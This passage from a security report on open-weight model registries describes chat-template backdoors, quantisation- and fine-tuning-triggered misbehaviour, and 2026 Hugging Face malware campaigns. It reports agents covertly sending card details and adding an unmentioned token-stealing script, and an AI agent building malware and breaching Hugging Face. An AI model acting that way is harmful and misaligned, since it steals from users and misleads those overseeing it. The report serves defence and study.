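An attacker can also create a backdoor without changing the weights, by editing the chat template, which produces the text the model reads before every reply. Templates can contain conditions for legitimate features such as tool calls, and an attacker can add a condition that inserts their own instructions.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, define the attack formally. In slightly simpler notation, let *C*(*m*) be the text that the original template produces from a conversation *m*, and let *p* be the hidden instruction. The altered template produces:

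- *p* followed by *C*(*m*), if the user's latest message contains the trigger
- *C*(*m*), if it doesn't

Without the trigger, the model receives the same text as before, so it behaves exactly like the original. The trigger adds the hidden instruction at the top of the system message, above anything the operator wrote there. Developers train models to give this position special authority. The attacker needs only an edited copy of a popular model and an account to upload it from, not training data or powerful hardware.

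The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. In one experiment, the trigger was the phrase "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. They compared the clean and altered templates, each with and without the phrase, on 500 factual questions per combination. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the altered template and the phrase were used together, but neither made much difference alone. The errors were hard to spot. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had originally planned for him, the model with the backdoor active confidently answered that he was to become a doctor, when the correct answer is a priest.

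In another experiment, the hidden instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. With the trigger, the models put a visible link in about 90% of answers, a link inside an invisible HTML comment in 81%, and an encoded link in 67%. They never included the address when the trigger was absent.

The team also repeated its tests with three of the 18 models on four inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate its replies. The results on Ollama, vLLM and SGLang differed from those on llama.cpp by less than 5% on average. This is unsurprising, because each engine runs the template before passing any text to the model.

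The consequences are worse when the model controls an agent. Fogel and colleagues gave a shopping agent a model with an altered template and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. The trigger was the wording of the card form at checkout. In all four trials that reached the form, the agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. In a second demonstration, a developer asked a coding agent to make a web application "production ready". The agent did so but also added a script that stole login tokens from people who opened the application, and it didn't mention the script in its summary.

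Results varied more in larger tests. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, the hidden instruction succeeded in 69% of triggered cases with GPT-OSS-20B and 61% with Mistral-8B, but only 19% with Qwen3-8B. The researchers attribute the low figure to Qwen3's long written reasoning, which often stayed on the user's task or ran out of space, and they don't count it as a safety feature. But whenever the attack succeeded on Qwen3, the reasoning explicitly mentioned the hidden instruction, so a user who read it could have noticed the attack.

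Fogel and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that their chat-template attack bypasses every prompt-injection defence they tested. One defence cut the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any ordinary task. The others had almost no effect. These defences look for hostile instructions in users' messages, documents and web pages, but the attack's instruction comes from the template.

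Restricting what a template may run doesn't help either. In 2024 the developers of llama-cpp-python, a popular program for running GGUF models, fixed a flaw that let a malicious template execute code on the user's machine. But an altered template like those Fogel and colleagues describe uses only the ordinary features of the templating language, so it still works on a fully updated system. *BadTemplate* (2026) demonstrates a similar attack on chat models used to classify text, and ThreatRoundup reports malicious templates in models on Hugging Face.

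People can read templates, which helps defenders. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates among more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, and a registry could plausibly review that many. Users can also compare a downloaded template line by line with the original publisher's, although many differences will be legitimate customisation.

### Behaviour that appears after quantisation or fine-tuning

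A trigger can be something in the conversation or something people do to the model after downloading it, such as quantising it.

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a small number of values, so many different full-precision models become the same quantised model. If a scheme rounded to whole numbers, 2.6 and 3.4 would both become 3. An attacker can therefore publish a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after rounding.

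*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this for the most widely used GGUF quantisation methods. These are harder to attack than simple rounding because they adjust the scale to fit each block of weights, so an attacker can't calculate exactly which changes will disappear. The researchers trained a model to misbehave, then trained the misbehaviour out of the full-precision version while keeping most weights within ranges that would probably still round to the same values.

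The tests covered three models and nine GGUF formats. The reported gap between the full-precision and quantised versions was 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting particular content into answers, and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests. An attacker can target all nine formats with one model. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) develops a newer training method for the same kind of attack on simpler quantisation schemes.

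These attacks can lead an honest volunteer to distribute a harmful model. In the scenario that Egashira and colleagues describe, a community member downloads a model that passes its tests, quantises it and uploads the copies for others. An allowlist that includes the volunteer would let the harmful copies through. Testing the quantised copy should work better than testing for a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase, because the bad behaviour needs no further trigger. The volunteer could also be the attacker. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that people who make quantised copies are well placed to add a backdoor, since many local users run those copies rather than the originals.

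Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes harmful behaviour that stays dormant until the user trains the model further. The attacker simulates the user's training in advance, as *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The attack works much less often when the user's training task conflicts with the hidden behaviour, and it isn't clear how far it extends to other kinds of training. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) applies the idea to vision encoders, which turn images into numbers for a model, in cases where the user retrains the whole encoder. A company that fell for such an attack would probably blame its own training data, because the model had behaved well before the company trained it.

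Even the choice of computer can act as a trigger. Different processors round numbers slightly differently as they compute, and the differences are normally too small to matter. *Weight2Shell* (2026), from the security company CertiK, shows how an attacker can train a model to depend on one of these differences. The demonstration model behaved normally on an Nvidia GPU but ran a shell command on an Apple computer, with the same weights. CertiK advises people to audit a model on the hardware where they will use it, which a registry can't do for someone with a laptop if it tests uploads on its own servers.

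## Why can a one-off fine-tune be risky when its uploader means no harm?

Most people who upload a fine-tune probably mean no harm. They trained a model for their own project and shared the result. The model can still cause harm if the training changed something they never checked.

The best-studied example is the loss of refusals. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and further training can weaken this behaviour even when the new data is harmless. This matters a great deal to a company that lets the public talk to the model, though it may not matter to one that uses a fine-tune to sort its own invoices.

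### How harmless data weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a leading model on an ordinary set of instructions and answers, with no harmful examples, and it then complied with more harmful requests. Their 2023 paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, was the first to report this effect. Other teams have since found the same effect in several families of open models, according to *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026).

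Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the answers in the new data more likely. If the data contains no refusals, nothing protects the weights that produce them. One theory is that refusals depend on a small part of the model, which ordinary training overwrites. Seth and colleagues note that this theory is disputed by other researchers, who could not cleanly separate the changes that affect safety from those that affect ability.

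Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked a model's weights during training. They trained a copy of the model on harmful examples and used the difference between its weights and the original weights as a "danger direction". They then fine-tuned the original model on harmless data and measured how far its weights moved in that direction. The measure is the inner product ⟨θₜ − θ₀, *v*⟩, where θ₀ is the original weights, θₜ is the weights after *t* training steps, and *v* is the danger direction scaled to length 1.

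As Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was trained on 5,000 examples from a public dataset called Dolly, this number rose steadily. But the model's safety score, where higher is safer, slipped only from about 5 to 4 while most of the movement took place, then fell below 1 even though the movement had slowed. A fine-tuner who tests an early version and finds it nearly as safe as the original could therefore be badly wrong about the finished model.

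The team also scored individual training examples by whether one training step on each would move the weights more towards the danger direction or towards a "safety direction", which they had made in a similar way. They ranked the Dolly examples by this score, took five sets of 1,000 from top to bottom, and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each set. The copy trained on the riskiest set complied with 71% of harmful requests, and the others complied with 29%, 10%, 7% and 3%.

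Two people could take the same base model and the same amount of harmless data from the same public dataset, and one could end up with a far more dangerous model without knowing it. A filter for toxic text would not help, because the examples aren't toxic. These figures come from harsh training, though, in which Wang and colleagues made ten passes through the data at a learning rate they chose to increase the damage. In a test that updated all the weights at a lower learning rate, compliance ranged only from 3% to 11%.

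### Measurements on real fine-tunes

Laboratory experiments can't show how much safety the fine-tunes on a public registry have lost, so Han and Takahashi (2026) tested some of them in *Safety Direction Adapter*. In January 2026 they listed the small language models with the most derivatives on Hugging Face and collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of the top four. They filtered these by keyword, had a language model assess the model cards, and picked a varied group by hand. The main study covers two families, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. The sample is not random and favours models with better documentation.

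They compared each model with the official chat version of its base on 15 public benchmarks. The table gives the change in two of the scores, in percentage points. The safety score measures how often the model resists harmful requests, and the other measures how often it answers harmless requests that look risky. In both columns, a negative number means the model did worse than the official chat version.

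| Model | Purpose | Safety | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B family** | | | |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Following instructions | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| APIGen-FC | Calling software functions | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| CyberXP Agent | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +10.3 |
| code-instruct | Writing code | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Safe conversation | −14.2 | −0.8 |
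| Abliterated | Removing refusals | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| Original model before chat training | Starting point for fine-tunes | −17.5 | +3.5 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B family** | | | |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Calling software functions | +18.5 | −29.7 |
| DynaGuard | Checking content against rules | +0.5 | −23.0 |
| Sushi-Coder | Writing code | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful | Trained on harmful data | −2.7 | −18.6 |

Han and Takahashi report an average safety loss of 4.9 points for the Llama family and no average loss for Qwen. But the Llama average includes a model made to remove refusals and Meta's own model from before chat training. Without those two models, the average loss is 3.3 points.

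Even that may overstate the damage from fine-tuning. In the layer the researchers compared, the weights of Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct differ from those of Meta's chat model by 18.3%, exactly as much as the original model's did before chat training. The other Llama fine-tunes differ by less than 4%. The makers of these two probably started from the original model, so fine-tuning had few refusals to remove. The remaining four harmless Llama fine-tunes lost an average of only 0.6 points.

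A model that never had safeguards is as bad for users as one that lost them. Someone who sees "Llama 3.2" in a model's name might assume that the model has Meta's safety training. The developer of Aegis-SFT-DPO had even trained it on a content-safety dataset.

The results vary too much to support a general rule. Of the nine fine-tunes with a harmless purpose, six scored lower on safety and three scored higher. Qwen3-1.7B-FC gained the most, but it also refused harmless requests much more often, so it may be refusing more of everything. The Abliterated model lost less safety than a fine-tune for calling functions, which suggests that the attempt to remove its refusals barely worked.

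Small differences in the table mean little because the three language models that judged the answers by majority vote were unanimous on only 22% of the roughly 276,000 answers checked. Every model tested also had standing instructions to refuse unsafe requests, so the losses could be larger for people who run the models without those instructions.

### Why the base model's evaluation doesn't carry over

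The harmless fine-tunes above range from 14 points worse to 18 points better on safety than their base models, so users can't estimate a fine-tune's safety by adjusting the laboratory's result for the base model by a fixed amount.

Toh and Jain argue, without measuring it, that the gap between the model a laboratory evaluated and the model people use widens with each generation. The laboratory can't monitor later versions, withdraw them or send them a safety update, and nobody has to test a version before uploading it. Some fine-tunes become safer, so it is more accurate to say that uncertainty grows with each generation than that safety always falls.

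### What model cards leave out

A good model card could close part of the gap by stating what the publisher changed and tested. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, examined 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. They found a licence for 73%, a dataset for 39%, technical limitations for 17% and an assessment of safety risks for 10%. Their work extends a 2024 study by Pepe and colleagues, *How Do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?*, which found little disclosure of datasets, bias or licences.

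The figures are lower when researchers include rarely downloaded models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1.9 million models, of which 7.1% had a training dataset listed in their metadata and 29.6% had a base model listed.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90% of the 100 model cards it examined, but large gaps in the categories that matter most for safety. A card can therefore look thorough without including any information about whether the model refuses harmful requests.

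Han and Takahashi used a language model to assess 1,298 model cards for fine-tunes. It classified 82% as describing the task, 28% the dataset and 11% any safety measure or aim. Only about 5% covered the task, training method, dataset and safety together. The sample included only cards that contained words about training or safety, so the percentages are probably lower for fine-tunes in general.

Good documentation practices tend to go together. Among the models Erfan and colleagues examined, 49% of those that named both a paper and a dataset also described technical limitations, compared with 7% of those that named neither. Still, a thin model card does not prove that a model is bad, since even popular models from large companies attract complaints about documentation. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 662 discussions of 38 widely used models and found documentation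 and tutorials among the topics in 72 of them.

### Accounts with one upload

Making a fine-tune takes little effort. *Lost in Refusal* (2026), a study of fine-tuning in several languages, reports that training on 1,800 examples took about 78 minutes on an Apple laptop. An upload is therefore weak evidence that anyone spent long on it or plans to return to it.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified at least 1,055 accounts that had published a model with its refusals removed, and 61% of them had published only one such model. This is the closest available count of one-off publishers, but it is rough because some of these accounts may also publish other kinds of models.

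An account with a single upload gives users little to go on:

- **Maintenance.** The publisher may never update the model when a better base comes out or a file format turns out to be unsafe.
- **A contact.** Hugging Face lets users post questions about a model, but the publisher may not be reading them.
- **A record.** Users can't see how the publisher's earlier models performed or how they dealt with mistakes.
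- **A reason to fix errors.** A company with hundreds of models and paying customers loses something when one of them fails. A person who has moved on to another project loses almost nothing.

These gaps matter more because the person who made a fine-tune is usually best placed to repair it. Methods that protect refusals during training need the original training data, which most publishers don't identify. Users can still try to patch the finished model, but few who download it with one line of code will do so. Han and Takahashi made a small adapter that raised the Llama group's average safety score by 8.5 points, to above the score of Meta's chat model, but the patched models also refused slightly more harmless requests.

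An account with many uploads may not stay online either. The account Triangle104 had published 936 compressed copies of uncensored models, but its profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had finished collecting data.

### Uncensored models

Some publishers deliberately remove refusals and advertise this with tags such as "uncensored", "abliterated" or "heretic". The July 2026 count of more than 6,500 covers only models with these tags. 10a Labs searched more widely and found 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 were original models and most of the others were compressed copies. The totals are approximate because a language model sorted the repositories and nobody checked the results by hand.

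The number of uncensored models has grown quickly because they have become easy to make. Heretic, a free tool released in late 2025, removes a model's refusals with a single command. Publishers added about 89 original uncensored models a month before its release and about 338 a month afterwards.

People want these models partly because ordinary ones refuse too much. In Han and Takahashi's tests, Meta's small Llama chat model refused nearly three-quarters of the harmless requests that looked risky. A novelist writing a murder or a security analyst studying a virus could easily get such refusals. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that the process simply "turns a model into an answering machine".

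Some users do intend harm. 10a Labs classified 25% of 1,643 applications built on uncensored models as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve good or bad purposes, and the largest group was general chatbots.

The laboratories that made the base models are unlikely to vouch for uncensored versions, since they added the refusals on purpose. The nearest thing to an endorsement comes from companies that sell uncensored models. For example, Venice.ai commissioned one based on a Mistral model and offers access to it. Other accounts then published 73 converted copies, and Venice's name on the original is little evidence that those copies are intact.

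An allowlist of established laboratories will exclude nearly all uncensored models. Anyone with a legitimate need for one can run a tool such as Heretic on the official release. They then don't have to trust an unknown uploader, who might have attached malware, but they still need to test the modified model.

### Skilled and careful fine-tuners

Many individual fine-tuners know what they are doing, and a rule against unknown publishers treats them unfairly. Vikhr-Instruct scored 6 points higher on safety than Meta's chat model while refusing barely any more harmless requests. Safety notes are evidently a poor substitute for measuring safety, since Vikhr-Instruct's model card has none, while the card for Aegis-SFT-DPO, which had the lowest safety score of the harmless Llama fine-tunes, has one.

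The most useful evidence that a publisher has been careful is a comparison of the fine-tune with its exact base model on the same harmful and harmless prompts. *Lost in Refusal* recommends running the safety tests in every language the model will serve, including languages absent from the training data, and asking a native speaker to read a sample of the answers. It also suggests adding a few dozen of the base model's own refusals to the training data, with five copies of each, and measuring how many unnecessary refusals this causes. A publisher who reports such checks has at least thought about the problem. Naming the dataset and training settings lets others confirm the results, and a history of answering bug reports suggests that the publisher will correct mistakes.

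Users can also compare a fine-tune with its base model themselves, without knowing anything about the publisher. Lost refusals are much easier to find than a deliberate backdoor, because they show up without a secret trigger. If the base model complies with 15 out of 300 harmful prompts and the fine-tune complies with 45 out of the same 300, the difference is too large to blame on chance.

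## What have attacks on model registries looked like, and how common are they?

Deliberately harmful models are probably much rarer than carelessly made ones, but security researchers described several attack campaigns on Hugging Face in 2026.

In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that could run harmful code when loaded. A year later ReversingLabs found two models that used a trick it named nullifAI. Their makers had compressed the files with 7z instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, the registry's pickle scanner apparently didn't recognise the files as pickles. The models looked like a proof of concept (a demonstration that a technique works) rather than an attack on anyone in particular.

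The 2026 cases differ mainly in what a victim had to do.

| Case | Posed as | What set off the attack | What it gave the attacker | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model`, March | A Qwen2 model | Loading the weights | Control of the machine | 108 |
| `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, May | OpenAI's Privacy Filter | Running a script | Passwords and cryptocurrency wallets | About 244,000, almost certainly inflated |
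| Fake Qwen2 models, September and October | Small test models | Loading with remote code allowed | Computing power for mining | More than 32,000 |
| `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, November | A fine-tune of Llama 3.2 | Loading with remote code allowed | Keys and passwords | – |
| Two Mir2k models, November | Uncensored models | Pasting a command that the model printed | Control of the machine, passwords, mining | 1,946 by 27 November |
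| Three timdedid models, November | Uncensored models for security work | An agent running a command | Unknown | 482 by 27 November |

### Fake copies of well-known models

The March attack was an ordinary pickle attack with an unusual disguise. Someone uploaded what appeared to be a model from Alibaba's Qwen2 family, with a configuration that described 24 layers. Such a model would need about 300 MB of weights, but the weights file was only 10.2 KB. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), the file contained only an instruction to open a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's server that lets the attacker type commands on the victim's machine.

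After three days, none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged the file, even though it contained the command as plain text. The uploader had packed the pickle in an old format that PyTorch could still open but the scanners couldn't read. Other researchers had already published this trick, but in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) say they believe this was its first use in a real attack. The attacker made five uploads within 11 minutes on the second day, probably while still adjusting the payload. Hugging Face removed the model within two days of the researchers' report. A person could have spotted the fake without a scanner because the file was about 30,000 times too small.

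The attack in May imitated Privacy Filter, OpenAI's model for finding and removing personal information in text, which OpenAI had released in April (The Hacker News, 2026). By 7 May a fake version at `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` was the top trending repository on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer found that the uploader had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's PDF. The main difference was the instructions to download the repository and run `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on other systems.

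The script first created a dummy model and printed fake training output, so anyone watching saw roughly what they expected. Then a function whose name suggested it verified checksums fetched a command from a public text-sharing page and ran it in a hidden window. The attacker could change the attack by editing that page, without touching the repository. On Windows, the last step installed a program that collected browser passwords and cookies, Discord logins, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. On Linux and macOS, the script failed without an error message.

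Nearly all of the fake repository's popularity was also manufactured. It collected about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, or nearly four a second. It also had 667 likes, and HiddenLayer found that 504 of the accounts behind them were named with a first name, a last name and three digits, while 153 were named with an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only ten accounts fitted neither pattern.

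Some of the suspicious accounts also followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories with nearly the same script on 24 April, including `DeepSeek-V4-Pro` and `Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-APEX-GGUF`. The attacker had therefore been active on the site for at least 13 days when HiddenLayer found the fake Privacy Filter.

In September and October, an attacker targeted people who run models on servers with powerful GPUs. Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, according to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). The repositories posed as small Qwen2 models that an administrator might load to test a new server. If the administrator allowed remote code, the attacker's script ran before any weights loaded.

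The most popular of these repositories, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. The script also deleted any other miners it found on the machine, and some versions opened a reverse shell.

The first wave was discovered because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the linked accounts, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. A later version included a script that could break out of a container, an isolated environment that many people use to run software they don't fully trust. When Antipov's article came out on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the most popular model, but a copy under another account was still available.

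Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000 in a currency called Pearl. The company also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator intervened. This is the best evidence from any of the 2026 cases that an attack reached real victims. But $5,000 is small for a campaign with 32,000 downloads, so most of them probably didn't lead to a working miner.

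### Malware from an AI agent

JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent made the fake Llama fine-tune of 24 November. The agent was ARTEX, an offensive security tool running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Nobody has identified the person directing it.

The agent had given the repository three ways to run harmful code: remote code, two pickle files, and a chat template that tried to escape the restricted environment where Transformers runs templates. Current versions of PyTorch and Transformers block the pickles and the template by default, so remote code was the main danger. The code gathered passwords and keys from the machine's settings and saved them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A company that looks for connections to unknown servers would have seen only traffic to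 Hugging Face, which its developers use every day.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and leaked its own OpenAI key and database password. Five hours later, the same account, under a new name, published `mistral-7b-utterance`. This repository had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to inspect, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. It seemed to target one model-serving platform.

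Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a victim other than the agent itself. One file was called `modeling_evil.py`, which suggests the agent, or the person behind it, was still experimenting. A more careful agent could produce many such repositories with little effort, each with a different name and slightly different code.

### A trojan at the end of a model file

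The Mir2k attack combined two parts of a GGUF file that most users never look at, the chat template and the space after the last tensor. Software ignores that space when it loads the model, and Düzgün found that Mir2k had placed a Windows program there in two uncensored models.

In one file, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, Mir2k had compressed the program, which removed the byte patterns that identify a Windows executable. File size didn't help users detect the program, because its 11.47 MB would add only roughly 0.25% to a model with 9 billion parameters, which takes up about 4.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

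The program could not start by itself. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) sets out how Mir2k added the trigger later:

- **22 November:** The new account created 14 repositories. Twelve were empty and had the names of models that people were expecting, such as `Qwen4-27B`.
- **22 to 24 November:** It uploaded the two models with the program attached and with harmless chat templates.
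- **26 November:** It replaced both templates, twice. The new ones told the model, in French, to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language.

If a user pasted that line into PowerShell, it searched their files for the largest GGUF model, extracted the program from the end of that file and ran it. The first version searched only the Downloads folder, while the second searched the user's whole profile. The program, called ollie, could record keystrokes, take webcam pictures, steal browser passwords and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. It also marked itself as critical to Windows, so stopping it crashed the machine.

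On 24 November, either model would have worked well in a test, and its template would have shown nothing wrong. People who downloaded the models before 26 November have the trojan on their disks but not the command that starts it. Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attack that combined a program placed after the last tensor with a template switched on days later.

The timdedid models were simpler. The account published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model with an altered template. If the user's latest message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download a script from the internet and run it in a hidden window. Fogel and colleagues had demonstrated this kind of attack in the laboratory. "What is" is so common that almost anyone testing the model would have triggered the instruction. But it could do harm only if the model was controlling an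 agent with access to PowerShell, so someone who only chatted with it might have noticed nothing. Düzgün could not recover the script, and its purpose is unknown.

Hugging Face seems to have disabled the five models within about a day of Düzgün's report, by which time downloads had risen from 2,428 to 2,807. Düzgün listed all five as available on 27 November. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reported on 28 November that Hugging Face had disabled them, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, confirmed this the next day through the registry's API. ThreatRoundup repeated Düzgün's listing on 2 December, when it was already out of date.

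The takedown did not remove every copy. On 29 November, Cornelißen found one of the timdedid models on Ollama, where it had 173 downloads. Its hash, a number calculated from a file's contents, matched the malicious file's hash.

### Attacks that use the site but not its models

Some attackers use Hugging Face only to host files or web pages. In February 2026 the security company Bitdefender described a campaign that stored Android malware there, according to TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign* (2026). The victims were people who installed fake security apps on their phones, not people looking for models.

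On 1 December JFrog reported 3,501 pages on Spaces, the part of Hugging Face that normally hosts demonstrations of AI models. The pages advertised cheats for computer games and sent visitors to malware. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports that the linked GitHub accounts had given each other around 340,000 stars, about 200 per repository, to look trustworthy. These cases should not count towards the number of malicious models, but they show how easily an attacker can fake popularity.

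An intrusion into the registry itself would be more serious, because an attacker who altered its contents could reach the users of every publisher on the site, including publishers on their allowlists. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. The company had seen no evidence that the attacker altered public models, datasets or Spaces, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

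### How common malicious models are

Three large searches of Hugging Face give a rough idea of how common malicious models are. Ali and Case loaded and ran recent uploads and recorded what each did to the machine. MalHug, a 2024 study they cite, looked for suspicious code in model files and dataset scripts. Düzgün looked for altered templates and hidden bytes, and Faisal reports how many GGUF repositories that search covered.

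| Search | Examined | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug, 2024 | More than 705,000 models | 91 | About 1 in 7,700 |
| Ali and Case, March to May 2026 | 105,000 recent uploads | 41 | About 1 in 2,560 |
| Ali and Case, continued to August 2026 | 224,164 models | 105 | About 1 in 2,130 |
| Düzgün, 26 November 2026 | 226,310 GGUF repositories | 5 | About 1 in 45,000 |

The searches looked for different things, so their results don't show that malicious models tripled after 2024 or that GGUF is the safest format. Düzgün's search would miss a harmful pickle or Python file, and Ali and Case's would miss a template that makes a model give bad advice. The rate also depends on the denominator. Düzgün's headline figure is five among all 3.27 million repositories, or about 1 in 655,000, but most of those repositories contain no GGUF file and so couldn't have hidden a program in one.

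Timing also affects the counts. Ali and Case found each of their 41 models within 23 days of its first upload, often before anyone had removed it. Düzgün examined what was on the site on a single day, which excluded models that were no longer there, such as the fake Llama fine-tune that had disappeared two days earlier.

The figure of 41 needs the most caution because nearly all of those models were tests. Ali and Case describe only two as real-world malware: the reverse shell from March and a fake adapter that collected information about the machine and sent it to outside servers. Of the other 39 repositories, 36 have names that include "poc" (proof of concept), "bypass", "rce" (remote code execution) or "test". One of the remaining three only creates an empty file. Three accounts uploaded 19 of the 41, and a typical repository name is `pickle-scanner-bypass-smtplib-smtp`. These uploaders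 were apparently looking for gaps in scanners and made little effort to deceive anyone.

Elsewhere the same paper mentions four samples of real malware, and the other two come from the longer search that ended in August. One was disguised as a version of MiniLM, a small language model, and the other as a Llama model. If the two searches covered separate models, the total is 4 real attacks among 329,164 models, or about 1 in 82,000.

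That rate is probably too low. Ali and Case ran several other scanners on a sample of 10,000 models and checked the results by hand. They confirmed eight malicious models, and their own system had caught only five of them. The system also ran only on Linux, so it could not detect attacks that work only on Windows. The six anthfu repositories were uploaded in the middle of the first search period, but they do not appear to be among the 41. Their malware was in a script that users had to start themselves, so loading the model would not have run it.

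Attacks also come in bursts, so an average over a quiet period does little to predict the next campaign. With more than 3,500 new repositories a day, a rate of 1 in 82,000 would mean a real attack roughly every three weeks. But one attacker uploaded the 31 fake Qwen2 repositories within about two months, or around 1 in 7,000 uploads.

Ali and Case found no malicious models among 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. At Hugging Face's rate, they would have found about 12 and 4, respectively. Since most of the malicious models found on Hugging Face were tests, the difference may only reflect where researchers prefer to test attacks. The fake Qwen2 campaign reached ModelScope a few months later.

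Exposure also varied widely around this average. Someone who downloaded only from Alibaba's account had almost no exposure to any of these attacks. Someone looking for an uncensored GGUF model had much more, since all five malicious models Düzgün found were in that category. Five among the 12,360 uncensored repositories that 10a Labs counted would be about 1 in 2,500. The category has grown since that count, so the true rate in November was probably lower.

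### Downloads and victims

The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Nobody knows how many machines the trojan infected. To be infected, someone had to run Windows, either use the model after the template changed or download it again, and paste a strange command into PowerShell. Most of the 1,946 recorded downloads of the Mir2k models probably didn't lead to an infection.

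Automated systems also download models. The fake MiniLM that Ali and Case found already had 126 downloads when they detected it, within an hour of its upload. That many people probably hadn't discovered an unknown account's model so quickly, and some of the downloads may have come from scanners and programs that copy new repositories.

Test models also attract downloads. The 41 models flagged in the spring had 424 downloads in total, and 35 of them had none. The most downloaded was `joblib-scanner-bypass-poc`, with 192, compared with 108 for the reverse shell. Its name labels it a proof of concept, so probably few people mistook it for a useful model.

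A download count can also understate how many people were affected. A company may download a model once and copy it to many servers, and the Hugging Face figure for timdedid leaves out downloads of the copy on Ollama. Düzgün and Faisal treat the number of downloads as an upper limit on the number of people affected. That is reasonable for hobbyists who download models to their own computers, but less so for organisations.

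### What the attacks have in common

In all the main cases, the attackers used the name of a model that people were already looking for, and Mir2k also claimed the names of models that did not exist yet. The attackers could copy a model's name and description, but they could not put their files under the original publisher's namespace. The real Privacy Filter was at `openai/privacy-filter` and the fake was at `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. Both look plausible to someone who doesn't know which account OpenAI uses.

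Some of the accounts were new, including Mir2k's and the one behind the fake Llama fine-tune. An older account is only weak evidence that a model is safe, because attackers can hijack accounts. Most of the 175 Hugging Face accounts behind the game-cheat pages were created in 2025, but JFrog thinks the attackers had hijacked some of the 175.

Most of the attacks also needed the victim to run a script, remote code, a PowerShell command or an agent with too many permissions. The March reverse shell only required loading the model normally, but PyTorch's default restriction on pickles should stop it on an up-to-date machine. An unnecessary request to run code is therefore a good reason to stop. Transformers already includes the code for Qwen2 and Llama, so a small Qwen2 model that needs `trust_remote_code` should make people suspicious even if they know nothing about its publisher.

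None of these attackers is known to have trained a backdoor into a model's weights. They may not have needed to, since writing a malicious script and giving it a famous name is much easier. But the three searches looked for harmful code, hidden files and altered templates, so they could not have found a trained backdoor that only changes a model's answers.

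## What do a registry's signals and signatures prove about a publisher?

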